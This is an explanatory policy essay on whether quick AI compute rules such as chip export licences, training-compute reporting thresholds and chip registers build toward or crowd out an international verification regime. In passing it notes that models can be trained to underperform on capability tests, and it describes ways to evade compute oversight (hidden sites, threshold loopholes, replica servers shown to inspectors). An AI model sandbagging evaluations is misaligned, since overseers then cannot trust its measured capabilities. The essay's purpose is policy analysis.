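# Do Stopgap Compute Rules Build Toward Durable Verification or Crowd It Out?

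## What counts as a stopgap compute rule and as a verification regime

Compute, or computing power, is the hardware on which developers train and run AI systems, and also the amount of calculation it does. It became a major object of policy in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Export limits, reporting duties for large models and identity checks on cloud customers can take effect within a year or two. A system that lets outsiders check what developers and states do with their chips would take longer, and no government has built one. Some people who want such a system see the quick rules as its first stage, while others think the rules use up the political support it will need.

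### Why governments regulate chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms travel as files, but chips are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues draw four consequences from this in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, too many to buy or run unnoticed. Governments can allow some buyers to have chips and deny them to others. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Only a few firms, often just one, can do the work at several steps of the supply chain.

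According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

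Compute has limits as a basis for regulation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a given capability needs fewer chips each year. Some powerful specialised systems have never needed many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what the general models of its period used. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend using compute rules for risks that come from a small number of very large models.

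### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, floating-point operations, and give a chip's speed in FLOP per second; the two relate as distance does to speed. For a given training run:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Take 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

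30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known examples: 10^26 FLOP in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, and 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. The cluster in the example would pass the European figure in under ten days.

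The total is less exact than it looks. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large dataset. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, and the European Commission (2025) has issued guidelines on what to include. If a developer generates 100 private training samples with another model and keeps ten, the operations used to generate all 100 count. Failed experiments do not count, and neither does the training of a parent model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. Developers' estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent. For the run above, that margin allows estimates from about 0.7 to 1.35 × 10^26, so two honest engineers could put it on opposite sides of the American threshold. This matters less if officials use a threshold to pick out models for closer review, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends.

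### The usual stopgaps

A stopgap compute rule is a rule on AI chips or training compute that has known gaps and that a government can put into force within about two years. There are four common types.

- Reporting thresholds: developers must notify a government of models above a set amount of training compute. The count leaves out whatever a model gains from extra computation while it is running.
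- Know-your-customer checks (KYC): cloud companies must establish who their customers really are. A customer can still split its work among several providers or countries, or buy its own chips.
- Export licences: sellers need permission to ship advanced chips to certain countries, in the United States from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A licence gives officials no means of seeing a later resale through a third country, or remote use by someone they meant to exclude.
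- Chip registers: owners record which chips they hold and where. Officials learn nothing about unregistered chips, or about the work that registered ones do.

The gap in reporting thresholds is the hardest to close by adjusting a number. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference (running a finished model), finds that every existing threshold regime attaches duties only to training. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or draws many samples before answering. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing components of other models, or expanding a model. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold to catch such cases would also cover many ordinary models.

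In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared the American, European and British arrangements and found no independent technical way to confirm that a developer's reported figure is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every relevant run.

### What a verification regime has to do

A durable verification regime is a lasting arrangement of law, institutions and technology that lets outsiders check whether developers and states keep to limits on AI development. The people who run it obtain declarations, check that they are true, check that nothing is missing from them, and trigger a response when something is wrong.

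Stopgap rules already obtain some declarations. Checking that they are true is harder with computers than with most things inspectors visit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a way round this called compute accounting. A data centre logs what its chips have done. Verifiers rerun a sample of the logged work at a facility both sides trust, then check whether enough chip time remains unexplained for a violation. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and about 46 million at 60 per cent,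 so cautious verifiers would want the unexplained time to be well below 46 million chip-hours. Because developers can spread one training run over several sites, verifiers would have to add up the unexplained time from all of them.

Nuclear inspectors learned to look for what a declaration leaves out. According to a US Department of Energy history of safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 and reported the country to the UN Security Council. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that its safeguards agreements should be used to verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* still describes field inspections as establishing whether a state has accounted for all its nuclear material and whether it is running undeclared activities.

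*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly by RAND researchers, divides the search for undeclared AI activity into accounting for all use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the part most likely to defeat a regime. In the satellite study they rely on, an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones. A site of 1,000 chips uses cooling equipment like that on supermarkets and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. At the utilisation assumed above, a site of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and one of 1,000 would do so in under ten months. The smaller site would need about eight years to reach 10^26, so a limit there is far easier to police than one at 10^25. The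 satellite results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Against deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Much less work exists on how to respond to a suspected violation. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of scope. Enforcement within a single jurisdiction is familiar. Under the AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand information, order a model off the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But nobody has settled who would judge an ambiguous finding between rival states or what would follow from it, so a regime that is excellent at detection could still fail at this stage.

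One family of tools for these jobs combines inspections with chip registers and needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which states declare their data centres and keep a register of chips, while inspectors check a random sample and install cameras to confirm that the chips are not moved. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make them. The obstacle is political, since governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive sites.

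Security features on the chips themselves would require less physical access. A chip could log its work for later analysis or attest to its location. Both depend on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can make another device impersonate the chip. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford group's main report, that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so a rival state has reason to suspect a back door. Better engineering may not remove this problem, and they see more promise in separate devices, such as ones placed on the network connections between chips. These devices can use older, simpler components that both sides can inspect.

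The remaining family of methods is intelligence work, which includes satellite images, human sources and intercepted communications. Unlike the other methods, it does not require the consent of the state under scrutiny. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are closely related; they are quick to set up but only as reliable as the people who come forward. Baker and colleagues would combine several families so that each covers for failures in the others. They expect skilled opponents to be able to get round the technical ones until much more research is done. Ansari similarly judges that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

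Registers count as both stopgaps and verification tools. Officials who keep a register for export control already have much of the information needed for a first declaration under a verification regime, but whether anyone uses it that way depends on politics.

### Three possible relations

Adopting a stopgap can make a durable verification regime more likely, make it less likely, or have no effect. Crowding out is the harmful case, in which a weaker measure makes a stronger one less likely. Policy feedback is political scientists' term for the wider process in which an adopted policy changes the later politics of the same issue, for better or worse.

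Each of the three relations is a comparison between two probabilities. P1 is the chance of a verification regime by some date in a world with the stopgap, and P0 is the chance in a world that differs only in not having it. The stopgap builds toward verification if P1 is greater than P0, crowds it out if P1 is smaller, and makes no difference if they are equal. We can't observe the world without the stopgap, and a single outcome in the world with it is only weak evidence about P1. If, to use invented numbers, P0 is 20 per cent and P1 is 30 per cent, the stopgap helps a great deal, but there is still a 70 per cent chance that no regime follows.

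For the same reason, repeal alone proves none of the three. A repealed rule may leave behind trained officials, tested reporting forms and definitions that other legislatures copy, in which case it helped. It may instead leave behind a business coalition that organised to defeat it and then stayed organised. Or an incoming administration might have repealed the rule whether it was weak or strong, in which case the repeal mainly reflects a change of government. Survival is ambiguous too. Legislators can keep a weak rule for years because it lets them say they have dealt with the problem.

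Ansari argues that the 2023 executive order set an important precedent despite its revocation, because it showed that officials can administer reporting duties based on compute. Even if that is right, it shows only that such duties are feasible, not that the order influenced later rules. In February 2024, three months after the order, a California senator introduced a bill that also defined frontier models by a compute threshold. He may have borrowed the idea from the order, or from the scholars and AI companies that had been proposing such thresholds for some time.

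The answer also depends on what would have happened without the stopgap. Almost any reporting duty looks like progress compared with no rule at all, but the same duty may look like a harmful diversion compared with a strong statute that was close to passing. A stopgap can crowd out an alternative only if that alternative had a real chance of being adopted. The useful evidence is therefore fairly specific: a later law that copies a definition from the stopgap, staff who carry their methods from one programme to the next, a legislator who drops a stronger bill and cites the weaker rule as the reason, or a company whose opposition hardens once a rule is in place.

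The US rules make an unusually compact test case, since the cycle from first adoption to final withdrawal took less than two years:

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.
- January 2024: the Commerce Department proposes identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies.
- September 2024: BIS proposes regular reports from developers of large models and owners of large clusters.
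- January 2025: BIS issues the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips; days later President Trump revokes the 2023 order.
- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the Diffusion Rule.

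## The case that stopgap rules build toward verification

People who see stopgap rules as a first stage usually accept that the rules have gaps, but they argue that once a weak rule is in force, governments and companies have new reasons to want a better one. Writing in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, Belfield (2024) expected existing structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". For example, a government that makes its own developers report large training runs has a reason to press other governments for similar duties and some way of checking them, because otherwise foreign developers can undercut its own.

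Belfield is encouraged by how nuclear safeguards developed. The IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. He adds that governments need not commit to an AI treaty now. He expects the United States and its allies to tighten their chip export controls anyway, which would keep open the option of using their control over chip supply to support an international agency later.

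### Self-reinforcing feedback and sequencing

Belfield expects self-reinforcing policy feedback, in which a policy strengthens support for itself or for a stricter successor. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) identified two main feedback mechanisms. Policies create resources and incentives, as when a subsidy creates firms that want to keep it. They also supply information and cues that lead people to interpret politics in a particular way. For example, a reporting threshold might get legislators used to the idea that a model needs watching once its training passes a certain number of FLOP. Pierson described the research of his time as "mostly anecdotal".

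Later researchers applied the idea to climate policy, where the early measures are subsidies and technology standards and the stricter one is a price on carbon. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues call this process sequencing in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and develop it further in a journal article, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They describe four obstacles to a strict policy: its cost, industry opposition, inexperienced agencies, and inaction by other countries. A government adopts the strictest policy that these obstacles allow. If that policy weakens the most binding obstacle, the government can adopt stricter policies until another obstacle limits it.

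*Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) found such a sequence in California and the European Union. Support for clean technology built up industries with an interest in cutting emissions and made the technology cheaper, which made later measures politically easier. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found a consistent pattern of sequences towards carbon pricing across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters.

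That is broader evidence than a few case studies, but it has a serious limitation. The working-paper version, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), studies only countries that eventually adopted a national carbon price, so it can't show how many governments adopted the early policies and then stopped. Weaker policies usually came first in the countries studied, but they could either have helped bring about the carbon price or have delayed it by a decade.

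Pahle and colleagues set a more demanding test, in which a researcher should show that an obstacle existed, explain exactly how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They concede that this is very hard and offer their findings from California and Germany as a source of hypotheses. One of those findings suggests that early policies can also create opposition to stricter ones. Germany's subsidies created a renewable energy industry that, on anecdotal evidence, has become a significant opponent of stricter carbon pricing, because a higher carbon price would replace the subsidies it depends on. Meckling and colleagues also warn that sequencing can lock in costly policies and give excessive profits to the firms it favours.

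### Five ways a compute rule could help

The most straightforward benefit of stopgap rules is that agencies gain staff and routines. Germany's environment ministry began in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, as a nuclear safety body that knew little about energy policy. In 1991 it took charge of a law supporting renewable electricity, and its staff used what they learned to design the much more ambitious act of 2000. BIS could follow a similar path. Officials who handle AI chip licences learn how many chips a plausible data centre needs and which resellers appear repeatedly in suspicious orders, and inspectors under a verification regime would need much the same knowledge. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give BIS $450 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think even this would leave the bureau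 short of resources. Staff numbers are also a poor guide to influence. Germany's emissions trading authority has about 160 people, but according to Pahle and colleagues they mostly administer the existing scheme and do little to shape later policy.

Reports can also create baseline data, a record of what is normal that helps officials spot something odd. Most of the data BIS holds today makes a poor baseline. Export filings add up shipments over time, so they don't show which chips are in a building now. Two existing requirements provide better data. Foreign data centres with validated end-user status, a standing approval to receive US chips, must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Chip fabricators must report every quarter on certain customers that design chips.

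Baseline data could also help test how reliably inspectors can detect large training runs from electricity records. These runs draw high, steady power for weeks, so they might be detectable, but Ansari points out that no published study gives the rate of false alarms, and a climate simulation can look similar. A regulator could measure that rate if it had developers' reports of real training runs and power records from the same sites. A reporting threshold alone produces only the reports, so the regulator would also have to collect the power records.

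A definition or a number may become a norm that other governments copy. Belfield saw this happening in 2024, when he wrote that several jurisdictions had settled on thresholds of around 10^26 FLOP. The European figure is ten times lower, so the use of thresholds had spread further than that number. Even so, governments that count the same thing in the same units will find it easier to write a joint rule. Belfield also expects multinational developers to push for common standards, since they will not want to supply the same information in a dozen formats.

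American car standards show how copying can make rules stricter. Under the Clean Air Act, California can ask for permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the federal ones, and other states may then adopt California's. Pahle and colleagues describe repeated rounds of this process that led to stricter federal standards. Compute rules have no such legal mechanism. Copying them also achieves less, because a country that adopts another's reporting threshold still has no means of checking the reports.

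Companies build tools that they can reuse. Cloud providers already log chip-hours, power draw and network use to bill customers and detect fraud, and Ansari rates the use of these records for monitoring as deployable today. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with the company's servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that such a system would need firmware costing under $1 million and a server network costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Once a company has paid for this, a later rule that relies on it costs much less to meet. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that many verification mechanisms suit both domestic rules and treaties, so early work could be crucial even if governments only want domestic rules at first.

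The stopgap's role in prompting Nvidia's software is less clear. The software is optional, and no rule required the company to write it. Export controls created the smuggling problem that makes location checks useful, but Congress was also considering a bill to require such checks, and Nvidia may have been preparing for that.

Finally, companies that sell compliance services or have already paid for compliance may gain a stake in keeping the rule. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, recommends that the first climate policies concentrate on building new interest groups and converting existing ones. In 2010, for example, electricity utilities and renewable energy companies helped defend California's climate rules against a ballot initiative that would in effect have repealed them. The equivalent companies for compute would be those that screen chip buyers,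 audit exporters or sell location checks, along with chipmakers that have met a standard and want their rivals to bear the same cost.

This looks like the weakest of the five. Climate subsidies paid firms that then grew along with the policy, whereas compute rules mostly impose costs on the companies with the most political influence. Screening firms check buyers against many sanctions lists, so they would keep most of their business if a chip rule disappeared. Auditors accredited to check AI chip exports would depend on the rule far more, but that profession does not exist yet because BIS has no accreditation scheme. Location software costs little, so Nvidia has less reason to fight a location rule but also very little investment to protect by defending one.

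### Belfield's route from export controls to an agreement

Belfield describes the US chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime. He wants to turn them into what he calls a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its members to export nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. He proposes to get there in four phases:

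1. Chip register. Every advanced chip receives a unique identity, and producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Officials come out of this phase with a list of who should have which chips.
2. Chain of custody. Officials use the list to hold the last recorded owner responsible for any chip that goes missing, and auditors visit a random sample of suppliers and data centres. By the end, the governments have a register whose errors they know something about and people with experience of inspecting.
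3. On-chip features. The allied countries that make the chips require new ones to include such things as location checks, limits on connecting chips into large clusters, or a remote switch-off. Audited records give officials something to compare the chips' signals with. The features in turn let governments impose conditions that continue after a sale.
4. International agreement. Members withhold advanced chips from any state that stays outside the agency or fails its checks. The earlier phases have given them the means to see whether chips reach such a state anyway.

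The plan's main strength is that its first three phases make sense as plain export enforcement, so a government can adopt each of them for its own reasons, without believing in the treaty at the end. The plan could stall for the same reason. Running a good register does not oblige a government to take the last step, which makes a tool for controlling other countries' chips part of a system that imposes obligations on the government's own developers.

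The agency would need to develop separately, and Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which would test models together, agree on common methods, and later try out remote monitoring and inspections of data centres. He thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. That would leave the most important pair of rivals without a shared system of checks, although he argues that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls would help any later agreement by concentrating chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

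Belfield acknowledges that denying chips to a country encourages smuggling and the development of a domestic chip industry, and that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent having to qualify. He considers smuggling minor and Chinese self-sufficiency years or even decades away. If he is wrong, the supply of chips will stop being a reason to join before the fourth phase begins.

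### Testing ground and precedent

Avellar and Grunewald make a more limited argument for starting with export control. They examine checks on the location, buyers and uses of chips that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. The checks are mainly meant to enforce existing controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think introducing them would also test mechanisms for monitoring future international agreements on AI. The checks would be worth introducing even if no agreement came, so this argument relies less on later politics going well than Belfield's does.

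Inspectors also learn things from real enforcement that they might miss in a laboratory exercise. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they set up non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers so that the right equipment would appear to be in place during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that machines actually run and examine the labels for tampering, which would also be useful to inspectors under an AI treaty. However, smugglers differ from a state hiding a training run in its own data centre, so success against them would be only partial evidence that a method is ready for a treaty.

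Ansari argues from precedent that Executive Order 14110 showed compute reporting to be workable for both cloud providers and officials. He cautions that nobody tested whether such reports would be accurate and complete if a company tried to cheat. A verification regime has to get reliable figures from developers who may have a strong reason to give false ones, and the order provides no evidence that this can be done. The precedent is even weaker for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Ansari treats these as a duty the order imposed, but the Commerce Department had only proposed the rule that would have put them into effect.

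### How long a rule has to last

All five mechanisms need time, which is the weakest part of the case. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. A duty to report twice a year would produce two reports from each company in that time, hardly enough to establish what is normal. Germany's environment ministry had nine years between its first renewable energy law and the act of 2000. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, in which a chip counts its own operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. The total, five and a half to eight years, is longer than a US presidential term.

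Some benefits of a stopgap rule arrive sooner than others. A legislator can copy a definition within months of its publication, and a company may finish software before the rule that prompted it disappears. Staff expertise and business coalitions take much longer to develop, and they also depend on how long people expect the rule to last. A company that thinks the next president will repeal a reporting duty has good reason to do the minimum, perhaps with a spreadsheet and a law firm, and to put off building anything permanent.

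Pahle and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to write agency rules into statute, because an agency can undo its own rule but repealing a statute takes a legislative majority. California repeatedly let its agencies develop a policy first and then wrote it into law, as it did with its renewable electricity standard in 2002. The American compute rules of 2023 to 2025 were all executive measures. Belfield assumed that bipartisan support would keep the chip export controls in place for the foreseeable future. His route relies on those controls, so it is more exposed to a change in trade policy than to the fate of the 2023 order.

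Early repeal gives the mechanisms no time to work, so stronger evidence against the building view would be a stopgap that stayed in force for five or ten years while the agency gained no inspectors, nobody used the reports to check anything, and the next rule was no stricter. It would also count against the view if foreign governments copied a threshold but kept leaving out any duty to allow checks, or if companies that had paid to comply defended the weak rule against a stronger one, as German renewable firms reportedly did. The 2022 chip controls come closer to a fair test than the executive order does. In July 2026, almost four years after the controls began, Avellar and Grunewald still found BIS struggling with a small budget and outdated technology. That is a disappointing result for the mechanism that ought to be the most dependable, though the larger budget request may be a late sign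 that it is working.

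## The case that stopgap rules crowd verification out

Critics of quick rules can accept that agencies and companies learn from them and still object that fighting for them may be politically damaging. A verification regime is much harder for a legislature to accept than a reporting threshold, since it may bring foreign inspectors into the country's most sensitive data centres. Advocates who fight early for the threshold may lose credibility and acquire organised enemies, which would weaken their position when they ask for inspections.

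### Early rules on future risks

The policy researcher Anton Leicht made this case in December 2024 in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, which reviews the two years after the release of ChatGPT. During that time, people worried about advanced AI had unusual access to politicians, and they used it to seek rules on dangers that had not yet appeared, such as models that help amateurs make pathogens. Leicht accepts that the evidence for these risks is strong, but doubts that it was wise to seek binding rules so soon.

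His argument starts with timing. Companies face paperwork as soon as a reporting duty takes effect, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster some years later. Nobody's life gets visibly better in the meantime, so the rule has few natural defenders.

Advocates also risk their credibility. To win restrictive rules before a danger is visible, they have to describe it vividly. They usually hedge, but their caveats usually get lost in short meetings and press coverage, and politicians remember the dire scenario. If it does not come true, politicians are less likely to believe the next warning, which may rest on better evidence. Leicht thinks this happened with AI-assisted pathogens. Some decision-makers came to see the threat as far more urgent than the evidence justified, and advocates who had stressed it lost credibility when studies found limited current risks.

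Finally, a fight over a rule brings its opponents together. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, largely kept opposing it even after its sponsors made substantial concessions. In the next fight, they will already know one another and which attacks work. Supporters can also end up with awkward allies. European advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but to try to save the whole bill they joined a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the political right.

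Leicht doubts that this campaigning made comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028 much more likely. On his view, P1 is roughly equal to P0, and it could be lower given the damage he describes. The campaigns raised awareness, but he expects moderate harms from AI would have done so anyway.

This last step requires danger to grow fairly smoothly, and he says the argument is less persuasive if danger arrives in sudden jumps. There may then be no moderate harms to alert politicians, and no better moment to act. He adds that anyone who believed the first opportunity was the only one should have pushed harder for binding rules.

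The argument also fits some stopgaps better than others. Leicht's examples are safety laws, whose supporters had to persuade people of a future danger. Chip export controls draw much of their support from concern about China, and officials can justify a chip register by pointing to current smuggling. A reporting threshold for large models is much closer to Leicht's examples.

### Acting before the issue becomes popular

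Leicht at first became more cautious. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025), he warned advocates against quick wins such as state AI laws and told them to prioritise political capital "at almost all costs". But he also wrote that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", and that the first serious accident might be a catastrophe. By the summer of 2026, when ChinaTalk interviewed him for *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he saw very few scenarios in which warnings would grow steadily worse. He had come close to accepting the condition that he said would weaken his original argument.

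Leicht's advice on timing changed too. In 2024 he thought advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were tangible. In April 2026, *Seductive Salience* recommended settling rules that need precision, including frontier safety rules and international treaties, before AI becomes a major popular issue. After that, he expects politicians to link AI to whatever already angers their voters, such as job losses or big technology companies, and to write laws that suit the public mood.

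He told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration's abrupt intervention over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, was a logical result of having built no capacity beforehand. The resulting arrangements give defenders early access to a model so they can patch their software. Early access makes sense for hacking but does little against a model that can design pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen it might design.

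Across his writings, he objects more to loud, speculative fights than to early rules themselves. A dull technical stopgap, such as a chip register, could meet most of his later conditions if both parties negotiated it quietly.

### Satisfied demand, partisan repeal and outdated measures

A weak rule may remove the pressure for a stronger one. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expects Congress to consider AI legislation after the November midterm elections mainly because members will feel they have to do something. He also says that any compromise lowers an issue's profile and calms the debate. A verification regime is especially vulnerable to this because few voters will notice the difference between a law that requires developers to report and one that lets someone check those reports.

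State laws offer a possible example. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state adopted a milder transparency law, SB 53. In December 2025 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that New York's governor was trying to make her state's RAISE Act more like SB 53. California's weaker law had apparently limited how strict New York's would be. Without SB 53, however, she might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as California's governor did with SB 1047, and left New York without such a law.

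A rule that politicians associate with one party may also fall when that party loses power. In February 2025 Leicht thought AI safety was close enough to the Democrats to suffer retaliation, but not close enough for them to prioritize it when they returned to power. A strong rule from the same administration would face the same risk, so the risk is a reason to recruit supporters from both parties but not to hold out for a stricter rule. Some rules do survive a change of party. The chip controls of October 2022 also began under President Biden and remained in place after he left office.

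The opposite danger is that a crude measure stays in law after the technology has moved on. In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht describes how the drafters of the AI Act kept having to catch up. They first wrote rules for particular applications, then added rules for general-purpose models that used a compute threshold. Developers soon found ways to improve models by using more computation at run time. Leicht worries that such mistakes could "calcify misguided barriers". Putting rules in statute to protect them from partisan repeal makes this danger worse. Pahle and colleagues point out that a statute is harder to repeal than an agency rule, but it is also harder to correct for the same reason.

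### Is training compute still the right measure?

Legislators chose training compute for their thresholds when developers were improving models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more data. The gains were fairly predictable, so training compute could serve as a rough proxy for capability. It is a weaker proxy for reasoning models, because part of their ability comes from run-time computation, which a training threshold does not count.

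Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how far run-time compute can replace training compute. Raising run-time compute to between 100 and 1,000 times its efficient level usually allows about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more run-time compute allows 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. The estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

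The extra computation costs money each time the model answers. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the general figures imply a cost of $1 to $10, and the figures for mathematics and coding $1,000 to $10,000. Few companies could run a popular chatbot at those prices, but a person who needs a single dangerous answer might well pay.

The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo nevertheless expects officials with limited staff to rely heavily on that threshold because it gives them a definite cutoff. He thinks they would have to stretch the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute quite far to capture what makes reasoning models capable. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier if they no longer need enormous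 pre-training runs, which would leave regulators with more developers to watch.

He based part of his case on reports that larger pre-training runs were giving disappointing results, though he noted that others disputed those reports. But run-time reasoning is a problem for thresholds even if pre-training keeps improving models.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the SB 1047 veto, proposes a regulator that sets the threshold just above the training compute of the current generation of models. The regulator would require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above the threshold and restrict only those whose results justify it. If a generation proved harmless, the regulator would raise the threshold. Small developers would never have to pay for tests, whereas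 a regulator without a filter would have to demand expensive evaluations of every new model. Some alternative filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release. For reasoning models, Transformer suggests counting run-time compute as well, or covering any model with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, though it admits that the second option is "a bit of a fudge".

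This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, but it is less convincing on the models that the filter misses. A dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested, whereas a harmless one above it only has to go through one round of tests. Counting run-time compute would help only partly, because the amount depends on how people use the model after training ends. Other gaps are easier to close. For example, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, and assuming up to a tenfold saving in compute when a developer reuses an existing model.

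The thresholds were also less rigid than the fear of lock-in suggests. The European Commission can amend the EU figure and add other indicators. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Secretary to replace its provisional threshold with a fuller set of technical conditions, and SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition starting in 2027. But officials who have spent years building forms, expertise and software around training runs may find it harder to start measuring something else than to change a number.

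Many critics would prefer rules based directly on what a model can do. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety regulation of this kind in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September 2026. Such rules may well suit domestic law better, but they are harder to verify between rivals. Two governments can agree on a count of chip-hours more easily than on whether a model is dangerous, and developers can train a model to underperform on tests. Compute accounting, in which verifiers check how a data centre has used its chip time, covers run-time work as well as training, so an inspectorate built on it would adapt to reasoning models much better than one that could only look for large training runs.

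### Self-undermining feedback and backlash

Some policies weaken their own support. Jacobs and Weaver argued in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (2010) that such effects are likely to be very common, although most research had concentrated on policies that strengthen themselves. In 2015 they developed the idea of self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's own effects make a major change of direction more likely. This can happen in three ways. First, organised groups can suffer losses they did not expect. A cloud company might discover, for instance, that identity checks drive its foreign customers to competitors. Second, politicians can win over voters, who tend to resent losses, by drawing attention to the losses a policy has caused them. This matters less here because few voters would notice a compute rule. Third, new alternatives can become available, and capability tests may now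 be emerging as an alternative to compute thresholds.

A policy can undermine itself without crowding out a stronger one. A reporting threshold that loses support may be replaced by something better, while a weak rule with loyal defenders may block reform for years. The German renewable energy companies that reportedly opposed stricter carbon pricing were defending a successful policy. Companies' opposition to a threshold matters for verification mainly if they also come to oppose having anyone check their chips.

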